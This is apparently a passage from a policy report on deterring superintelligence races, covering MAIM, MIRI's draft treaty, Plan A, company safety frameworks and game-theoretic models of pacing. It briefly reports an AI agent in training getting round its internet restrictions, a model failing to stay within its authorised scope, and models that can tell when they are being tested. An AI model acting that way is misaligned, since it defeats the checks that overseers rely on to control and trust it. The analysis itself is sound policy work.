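Under MAIM, a state would first spy on a rival's project, then sabotage it quietly. If that failed, it would move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on the data centres, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. These steps become harsher when earlier ones fail, whereas those in the five states' schedule became harsher when the violations were worse. State X would therefore have several chances to stop a large project under MAIM, but would learn little from its ladder about whether a small one was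 safe.

The quiet steps can also fail to warn a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody knows who carried out an attack, since the risk of sabotage discourages a project either way. They also expect a rival to learn from early attacks that it has crossed a line. But State X won't learn this if it blames a failed training run on a software fault. To make the warning clear, the attacker would have to give up some of its secrecy, perhaps by sending a private message.

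### Seven conditions for deterrence

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) applies a checklist drawn from older research on deterrence and concludes that MAIM is unlikely to be effective or stable.

| Condition | MIRI's view of MAIM |
|---|---|
| Nobody can do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because a state can approach automated research in small steps |
| Others can monitor the red line | Poor, because foreign governments would be judging progress from a distance |
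| The deterring side can communicate the red line clearly | Poor, because the original proposal does not define it precisely |
| The deterring side is believably able to act | Doubtful, because sabotage would probably only delay a project |
| The deterring side is believably willing to act | Uncertain for open attacks, though a ladder lets it show determination by stages |
| The threatened harm exceeds the gain | Doubtful, because the gain might be world dominance |
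| The other side responds to costs and benefits | Unclear, because caution would help but fear and ambition would not |

MIRI considers choosing a red line the main problem. Hendrycks has since suggested drawing it at an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without any human involvement. He expects this to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. MIRI answers that it might go much faster, and that a state that waited until it began would have almost no room for error. An earlier line would be hard to place because a model that writes software well can also help with AI research, and even its developers can't predict how good the next one will be.

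The plan's reasoning is also circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Without inspections, though, other states can't tell when State X has crossed the line, so their threat is weak when they need it to win access. They could threaten State X's other assets instead, but MIRI thinks states would resist this as blackmail.

On the ability to act, MIRI notes that developers watch training closely and can restore a saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of its potential targets. In role-playing exercises about an AI race, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that the sample of exercises is small.

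Hendrycks and Khoja report that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, objected that a state which halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival wrecks. If the two losses are equal, C is zero in the earlier condition R > B/(B + C). Even a certain response would then only make State X indifferent, so it would have nothing to lose by going ahead.

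If sabotage succeeded, State X would at least lose what it had spent. Suppose the project costs 4 and would be worth 10, and State X puts the probability of successful sabotage at R. The project's expected value is then 10(1 − R) − 4, so State X holds back if R is above 60%. But if sabotage only delays the project and leaves State X with half the benefit, the expected value is 6 − 5R, which is positive even if sabotage is certain to succeed.

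Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence, because rivals can reserve their worst threats for the riskiest methods. Suppose State X could use a slower method that also costs 4, is worth 7, and draws no threats from rivals. If sabotage would destroy the whole benefit of the faster method, State X prefers the slower one if it thinks sabotage is more than 30% likely. So a threat too weak to stop AI development might still shift it to a less risky method, if rivals can tell the two methods apart from outside.

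### What rivals can observe

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computation and data centres are unreliable indicators of AI progress, because progress also depends on better algorithms, model designs and uses of data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors.

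Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies could understand it. They would have to watch at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone, some spread over several sites. Spying to check on a rival's research also looks much like spying to steal it, so the monitoring could raise tensions.

He worries that the United States might mistake China's stockpiling of chips for a national cloud computing service for a race to superintelligence, or might miss a new model design altogether. A frightened state would probably accept many false alarms to avoid one missed threat. In the earlier example of a preventive war, a state attacks once it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 20%. If it attacked whenever the chance was 25%, three out of four attacks would hit a country that posed no threat. A rival that understood this reasoning might decide to strike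 first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute the problem to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They argue that frightened states would attack one another even without MAIM, and would do so with less warning if they had no escalation ladder, dialogue or inspections. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but the threat still seems to deter rivals.

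In that example, everyone could see the effects of the act. A government knows when its power grid has failed, so the only uncertainty is how much damage it will tolerate. With AI research, State X would be unsure where the line was, and its rivals would also be unsure what State X was doing. Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they ask critics to compare MAIM with an unregulated race, which would involve the same uncertainties. Whether MAIM would make that race calmer is less clear. A known escalation ladder gives states more warning, but it also gives every state a reason to prepare the tools of sabotage in advance.

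### Force under Article XII

MIRI recommended drawing red lines earlier, around chip factories and large data centres, where governments could see violations more easily. Its draft agreement, which followed seven months later in November 2025, would limit training and ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites.

Under the draft, a dispute could go through these steps:

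1. A party raises a concern. The suspected party must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can approve an inspection. The suspected state must then let inspectors in within 24 hours.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls *Protective Actions*.
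4. Under Article XII, any party with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence may take Protective Actions itself. These include cyber operations, seizing chips, and destroying hardware by military force.

Except in urgent cases, a party should try other means, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, before taking Protective Actions. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, groups sanctions with the Article XII actions. In the full text, sanctions come before Protective Actions and are not among them, so the special rules for Protective Actions don't apply to sanctions.

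The draft leaves nearly every response to discretion. The Council "can" act on a violation, and a party "may" use force. It assigns no specific penalty to any breach, so a state that fails to declare some chips and a state that secretly trains a huge model face the same list of possible responses. Protective Actions must be "necessary and proportionate", but the state planning the attack judges this first, and the Council reviews the judgement afterwards.

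The firmest duties apply once an attack has begun. The attacking state must publicly explain its purpose, name its targets and say what would make it stop, though it can delay the statement for security reasons. It must end the operation when the threat is gone, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. These rules would give State X some assurance because it would know how to end an attack, though it would know much less about what might start one.

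The Council's need for American and Chinese consensus weakens the middle steps further. If China were the suspect, it could presumably block the inspection, the finding of a violation, and the call for sanctions. The United States could do the same, and could also block a finding that its own air strike had been excessive. The draft might therefore leave the two countries that matter most able only to question each other, impose sanctions on their own, or use force.

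*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose arguments Scher and colleagues draw on. The draft treaty would avoid that veto by creating a council of fifteen that usually decides by majority. It also presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so accusers would no longer have to prove what State X intended. But a run 1% over the limit would formally count as an attempt to build something able to destroy humanity.

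Scher and colleagues say openly that parties may use force, because they think a clear threat deters better than an implied one. They cite precedents such as the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Unlike in those cases, the parties to Article XII would promise in advance not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate. If State X had signed, it would have to let the four bomb its data centre without responding. It is hard to believe that any government would find this in its interest when the time came, so the four should probably plan for retaliation.

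Leaving the agreement would not protect State X either. It would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and the other parties could still attack it if it then pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to maintain, as North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed. They mention but do not include stronger barriers, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

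### Plan A and the destruction of chips

The AI Futures Project builds Plan A around a threat of that kind. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by forbidding very fast progress through automated research. They also make research at the most advanced training centres public, so cheating there is harder to hide.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can. The two governments would therefore take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and put them all in data centres that both could audit.

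Meanwhile the world would keep adding chips. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, this would make a race that began after the deal collapsed much faster and more dangerous than one without any deal. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without the deal. If it already had a 99% chance of causing human extinction, more speed could add only one percentage point, but if the chance was 10%, the failed deal could raise it far more.

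The AI Futures Project proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which each government could destroy the chips the other had added since the deal began if the deal broke down. They might do this with a kill switch, or by putting their data centres where the other could easily attack them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, describes Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, and worries that such sites would tempt someone to strike first.

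A kill switch seems to create less temptation to strike first than a bomb does, because destroying a rival's data centre doesn't destroy its switch, so the rival can still respond. But a government that had secretly disabled the switch in its own chips could destroy the other side's chips without fear of that response.

The plan offers few responses between talks and destruction. Governments would have to handle lesser disputes case by case, and State X might doubt that anyone would destroy years of investment over a few missing chips. Still, unlike most sanctions, destruction could deny State X its gain if carried out in time.

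Destroying each other's new chips would also make hidden chips more valuable. Suppose each side had 10 units of computing power when the deal began and has since added 90, and State X has hidden another 3. While all the chips are running, State X leads by 103 to 100, or 3%. After each side destroys the other's new chips, State X leads by 13 to 10, or 30%.

The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win, and concludes that a government would not find such a project worth trying. A reader of its blog objected that China might gain from the deal even if its secret project failed, because American progress would have slowed in the meantime. The estimate does not account for this other possible reason to cheat.

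Plan A is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Friedman reports that its creators give it only a 3–15% chance of happening and about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the second figure is right, the threat to destroy chips may well be tested.

### A coalition without the superpowers

Unlike Plan A and MIRI's draft, the plan for middle powers does not depend on American and Chinese consent to start. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. As an outsider pursued more dangerous research, members would jointly escalate from targeted sanctions to broad embargoes and then to complete economic isolation. In an extreme case, they would treat the research like an imminent armed attack, which would permit them to use force in self-defence.

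The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. This threshold protects early members from having to confront a superpower before the group is large enough to matter. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow. The hope is that one superpower would eventually join to put pressure on the other.

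A critic pointed out that the United States could pressure members one at a time and make leaving early attractive. One of the designers agreed and said the first version had not addressed this. The suggested remedies were very heavy penalties for leaving and having members so worried about superintelligence that American offers would have little appeal. A government that expects to lose any real independence if the United States wins the race has little reason to help it win in exchange for a trade deal.

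Suppose, for illustration, that ten members each value the coalition at 3, and American tariffs would cost one of them 10. That member would do better to leave. If all ten shared the loss equally, each would lose 1 and have reason to stay. If the United States put the same pressure on four members, each of the ten would lose 4, and they would all do better to give in. To share the loss, the other members would have to send money to the targeted country, because a tariff on its cars hurts that country even when the coalition acts together.

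Without such help, a penalty for leaving would have to exceed 7 to keep the member in. The other members might hesitate to impose it, because they would be punishing a partner for yielding to pressure that they feared too.

The coalition would also need something that outsiders couldn't easily replace. MIRI argues that an incomplete coalition can deter outsiders if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing. A few middle-sized economies have that kind of leverage. The Netherlands has ASML, and Taiwan has the leading manufacturer of AI chips. But Taiwan relies on possible American help against China, so joining an embargo of the United States would be unusually risky for it.

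If American or Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was only a few years away, they might accept enormous economic losses to get it first. The designers agree that even complete isolation might then fail, and they rely on the right of self-defence if it does. But most middle powers would struggle to believe their own threat to attack a superpower's data centres, and would find it even harder to convince others.

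### When the danger does the deterring

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, suggests that an agreement might not need such threats. Katzke and Futerman begin with two assumptions that people often use to justify a race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally and put their survival first. They argue that if both hold, racing defeats its own purpose, because it could provoke a war between great powers, end in the loss of control over the AI, or undermine liberal democracy.

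They conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma, each side prefers to comply as long as it expects the other to. States that grasped the danger would then need good evidence of each other's compliance, but little enforcement. An essay in Persuasion proposing a ban on superintelligence is similarly mild, suggesting export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as possible responses.

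The argument fits the model of deterrence used so far. Let W be what a state gains from controlling the first superintelligence, L what it loses if nobody can control it, and q the probability of losing control. If the other side complies, racing is worth (1 − q)W − qL. The state does better to comply when

q > W/(W + L).

This meets the earlier condition that a response should undo the gain. Here the danger itself takes the place of a strike, so nobody has to be willing to carry out the penalty.

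Suppose, for example, that W is 200, L is 1,000, and a state loses 200 if its rival gets and controls a superintelligence. If both states race, they are equally likely to win, but haste makes them more likely to lose control.

| Chance of losing control | Race while the other complies | Comply while the other complies | Race while the other races | Comply while the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
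| 20% if one races, 30% if both do | −40 | 0 | −300 | −360 |
| 10% if one races, 15% if both do | 80 | 0 | −150 | −280 |

The top row shows a trust dilemma. Neither side wants to race alone, but each would rather race than be the only one to comply. A state does better by complying if it is more than 60% sure the other will too, so inspections that provide this confidence could sustain the agreement without penalties.

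The bottom row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so an agreement would need penalties that reduce a cheater's payoff by more than 80 on average. The same two states would need almost no enforcement if they thought the risk was 20%, but a great deal if they thought it was 10%.

Expert opinion doesn't settle which row is closer to the truth. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of those who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. At 10%, a state with these payoffs would comply without enforcement only if it cared more than nine times as much about avoiding catastrophe as about winning. Many people surely care that much, but it is much less certain that their governments would act on it in secret.

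Two governments may also disagree about the risk. If one fears a 20% chance of losing control and the other a 10% chance, inspections might be enough for the first, but the second would still need to be deterred. Each might also trust its own laboratories more than its rival's. It would then see what its rival might build as the main danger in a race, which would give it a reason to try to win.

Katzke and Futerman's first danger, war between great powers, complicates the claim about enforcement. A race might cause a war because rivals would attack to stop it. If State X complies partly to avoid such an attack, the threat of attack helps enforce the agreement, even though the agreement doesn't mention it. MAIM also relies on fear of attack. Loss of control is different because it would harm State X even if every other government did nothing.

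The fear of losing control also does little to deter salami slicing, in which a state commits a series of small violations. A state may be certain that superintelligence would be a disaster and yet think it safe to exceed the training limit by 5%. The parties would therefore still want modest penalties for small violations.

Finally, the danger may change. MIRI's draft and Plan A are meant to give researchers time to make superintelligence safer. Suppose this research reduces the chance of losing control from 20% to 15% for a state that races alone. In the example, racing against a state that complies is then worth 0.85 × 200 − 0.15 × 1,000 = 20, up from −40. Two states that had kept the agreement for years without sanctions would now need sanctions to keep it.

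## Tripwires set by AI developers

AI companies have been setting tripwires for their own models since 2023. A company can do this without anyone else's consent, so company tripwires came into use before any agreement between states, and several were tested in practice in 2026. The companies' conduct is the best evidence so far of what happens when a model reaches a threshold announced in advance.

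### If-then commitments

In a September 2024 primer published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Holden Karnofsky explains in detail how an if-then commitment would work. He had helped develop the idea and later joined Anthropic. In his version, the developer also pledges to delay release or further development until the safeguards are ready.

His main example is a model that could guide a malicious amateur through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success. The developer may release such a model only in a form that would reliably prevent a determined person from getting the advice. It must also protect the model's weights well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep it. In practice, the developer would have to stop before it finished training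 the model, because a trained model has to be stored somewhere.

Tripwires appealed to people who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous, because those who expected the danger soon would get safeguards soon, and those who doubted it would lose little beyond the cost of testing.

Testing directly whether a model can help amateurs build a weapon would mean letting them try, so developers use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from dangerous, but passing one is little evidence that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposes *limit evals*, the hardest tests anyone could practically run. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model succeeded, no practical test could then show that it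 lacks the capability, and the developer should act as though it may have it.

Karnofsky would reserve tripwires for threats that could plausibly do more than $100 billion of damage, or would be fairly likely to do more than $10 billion, and that need difficult safeguards. If a safeguard is cheap, the developer should just add it. His six candidates are:

- advising amateurs on chemical or biological weapons
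- helping a state of moderate means build far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion much cheaper
- strengthening such a state's cyber operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of software flaws
- automating AI research

### What the companies promised

By 2024 three leading developers had published detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would write one. The table gives the responses as Karnofsky's primer described them.

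| Developer | Its thresholds | Condition for release | Condition for further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Low, medium, high and critical risk | Risk after safeguards is medium or lower | Risk after safeguards is high or lower |
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels | Strong protection against misuse and theft from level 3 | A pause whenever the safeguards are not ready |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Safeguards that the company chooses case by case | A hold on development, or additional protocols |

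The responses escalate from extra safeguards to restricted release to a pause, depending on how dangerous the model is rather than on whether anyone has committed misconduct. Google DeepMind left itself the most discretion. It could pause development or find another way to keep the model below the threshold, and it had not yet said which safeguards applied at each level.

Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The first version set a score above which work must stop, although OpenAI did the scoring. The second version drops the score and leaves OpenAI to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

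### When the pledges were tested

#### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the company now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other developers adopt them too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

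The new policy consists largely of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety work, and published risk reports. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to its change log, in April it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

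Readers of a LessWrong post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued over whether the original idea implied that a company would pause alone. One found it strange to read "if needed, we will delay" as meaning "unless others don't". But Karnofsky's primer had warned that commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone, so that only responsible developers kept them. Both readings have some support in the text. Whichever is right, a company can avoid breaking its promise by rewriting the rule before it reaches the threshold, so rivals and governments should give the promise less weight.

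#### OpenAI reaches its highest level

In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a coming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

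OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it had stronger safeguards, without waiting for proof that the model had reached critical capability, according to Security Buzz's *OpenAI Can't Rule Out Astra Has Reached Critical Cyber Capability*. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reported that the company also stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, as reasons for urgency.

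On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. OpenAI began releasing it two days later. At first, only a small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions, and wider access was to follow through a programme for defenders. Other users got a version with filters that might sometimes interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

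All of this fits the wording of the framework, which requires safeguards at the Critical level rather than a halt. Whether the safeguards were sufficient is harder to judge. The National CIO Review reported that in tests with people trying to get round the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, though other defences might still stop them. OpenAI decided that the safeguards were sufficient, on the advice of a group of its own leaders. An outsider who disagreed would struggle to show that the company had broken its commitment.

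#### Pauses that nobody had promised

That summer Anthropic also halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI went further and paused other training and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters.

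Anthropic paused some training six months after dropping its pledge to pause, and OpenAI paused even though its framework required only safeguards. A rival who had studied both companies' documents would have predicted their conduct poorly. At OpenAI, a model's actual behavior seems to have mattered at least as much as a capability threshold. Two companies over a few months are a very small sample, and neither pause shows what a developer would do if stopping meant permanently losing its lead.

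### Why rivals may disbelieve an alarm

A warning from one company protects everyone only if the other companies act on it, and they have reasons not to. OpenAI, for example, gains if its warning makes a competitor slow down, and a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model.

A company's conduct elsewhere can add to the doubt. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, says that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

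*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, analyses this suspicion. In its model, two competing labs each have a private system that warns them of danger. Each lab decides whether to begin an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

#### Thresholds too high to act on

The first result is a *hysteresis trap*. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it sets a very high risk threshold for acting, and even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action.

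An invented example shows how fear of falling behind raises the threshold for action. Suppose the safety project costs a lab 5 and would spare it a catastrophe that costs 100. If both labs start the project together, each benefits once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 5%. A lab that starts alone also loses 25 by falling behind, so it waits until the chance exceeds 30%. After a warning that the chance is 20%, both labs would benefit from starting together, but neither starts if it expects the other not to.

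#### Showing only the worst results

The second result is that a lab can destroy trust by choosing which evidence to disclose. Suppose that a harmless model gives an alarming result in 5% of tests, and that Lab A publishes three alarming results. If Lab A ran only those three tests, a harmless model would produce these results once in 8,000 cases. If it ran twenty tests and published the worst three, a harmless model would produce at least three alarming results about once in 13 cases. With fifty tests, this would happen almost half the time. Lab B can't tell how many tests Lab A ran, so it may reasonably dismiss the results.

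The model also implies that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself, probably in part because a lab gains little from exaggerating if its rival will soon find out. This is a problem for the leader, which sees a new danger first, when its rivals are least able to check. A company whose own models are nearly as good as Astra at hacking could test OpenAI's claim within weeks, while a company a year behind would have to trust the claim or wait.

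#### Accidents as warnings

An accident that everybody can see avoids some of this doubt, but may not be enough to slow the race. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a limited disaster makes developers more worried but leaves them nearly the same incentive to finish first, because the winner takes almost everything. It can speed up the race if a developer thinks it is more likely than its rival to achieve a safe outcome. A disaster helps only if it is severe enough to bring in new rules, such as liability for harm, that change the payoffs of the race. OpenAI's pauses after the summer's incidents show that an accident can slow the company responsible for a while, but not that it slows the others.

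### When two companies can hold back without a referee

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to "pace the frontier", or slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of several rival companies voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

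In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A *safety threshold*, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the danger does not fall as the firm moves further above the threshold. During a pause, existing models stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

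A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. It discounts future profits at rate r. The simplest case is a constant hazard λ, the rate at which disaster arrives above the threshold. Suppose both firms start level at the threshold. If they follow it at speed g forever, each one's profits grow at g(α − β), and for every unit of current profit the future is worth

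1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster but may end at any moment, so the future is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is at least as good for both when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), meaning the danger they avoid is at least as great as the growth they give up.

A leader has less reason to slow down alone. If it slows from 1 to g while the firm behind it keeps racing, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, and the rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. Slowing is then worthwhile only when λ > (1 − g)α. The two cutoffs create three regions, based on how dangerous it is to exceed the threshold. The table shows four cases using α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations. These values put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.

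| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Which can be an equilibrium | Longest hidden lead time that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Either | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Either | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing | Any |

In the middle region, at a hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up gets 0.340 if the rival keeps racing, compared with 0.345 if the leader had raced from the start. A promise or a meeting could help here by changing what each firm expects. At a hazard of 0.3, both firms would have to act against their interests to keep an agreement.

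The firms can sustain pacing with a tripwire of their own. Each follows the threshold as long as the other does, and races forever once the other stops. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But a single false report of cheating would end the restraint permanently.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because the firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. More patient firms also find it easier. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader races forever even in this cooperative equilibrium, because safety would take too long to catch up. Companies that could keep a pact today might therefore be unable to keep it after a few more years of racing.

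#### Hidden models

Companies usually have better models in their laboratories than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add this by letting a model stay invisible for a time L, after which the company deploys it and the rival finds out. A cheating firm can race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival then races as well. With a constant hazard, cheating is worth

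(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first part is what the cheat earns before the rival notices, and the second is what it earns afterwards. As L grows, more weight falls on the first part, which is the more profitable period.

At a hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and approaches 0.417 if it never does. Pacing is worth 0.400, so cheating becomes the better choice once L, the delay before the rival notices, exceeds 0.61 of the model's time units. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing can be sustained for only a seventh of that delay. Above the upper cutoff, it can be sustained for any delay, although with hidden models mutual racing is always a possible outcome too.

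The model assumes that a hidden system is harmless until its owner deploys it. This is too optimistic, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. The model also assumes that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, so they never argue about whether an alarm is real. Real companies do argue about this, so they face the difficulties in the ICML model as well as those in this one.

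### Evaluators inside the companies

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies would benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company and follow its research as it happens. They name METR, which tests AI models. Anthropic promised in September to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported.

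Evaluators who follow the whole process can answer questions that ordinary outside testers can't, such as whether a lab ran three tests or fifty. They could also watch how a model behaves in daily use, which helps because some models can tell when they are being tested. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out that outside testing so far depends on companies' willingness to cooperate. Embedded evaluators would depend on it too, since a company that let them in could ask them to leave.

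What they can achieve depends on whom they may tell. If they report only to the company's board, they may improve the company's safety, but the rival learns nothing and L gets no shorter. To sustain pacing, they would have to tell competitors or the public roughly how capable the hidden models are. They could do so without explaining how the models work, much as an arms inspector might report only that a warhead had passed a test.

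More openness is not always safer. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes a result from a model of two firms that must decide when to stop permanently. If a firm can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for confirmation before stopping itself, so both may wait. At middling levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore remove the equilibrium in which both stop early, and restore it only once detection is very fast. In that case, evaluators who reported twice a year might be worse than none, while weekly reports might work. With low trust, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise find that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster. A firm that learns it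 is far ahead may relax, while one that learns its rival has drawn level may cut corners.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

A company that fears pausing alone could promise to pause if its main rivals do. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm would give up little by making this promise, and it might lead both firms to switch from racing to pacing. The promise would need a trigger that the companies could check, such as a statement by evaluators at each company that training above an agreed capability had stopped. Without one, each company could delay its own pause until it had proof that the others had paused.

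Conditions tied to rivals can also loosen safeguards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines company policies that judge a model's danger against what a competitor's model already makes possible. This comparison is easier than estimating the absolute risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. But if two developers each allow a model 10% riskier than the other's latest, the risk can reach 2.6 times its original level after ten releases.

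*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much a single company can achieve alone. In its example, three labs racing at full speed spend half their computing power on making models more capable and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut that spending to almost nothing and the risk to 6%. If one lab adopts the same limit alone, the others reduce their share only to 35% and the risk is still 57%, so the lone lab achieves about 27% of what the common rule would.

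The inputs are illustrative, and the 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but the gain is much smaller.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold because each lab would gain by breaking it, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that voluntary restraint can last. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about what labs can do. Gan's labs choose one constant level of research and can't punish a rival that speeds up later, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond. Real companies can respond too, but only to what they can see, so the value of a conditional pledge depends heavily on the evaluators.

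#### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to slow down may also break American antitrust law, which restricts agreements that reduce competition. A pact to delay better products can look like such an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies.

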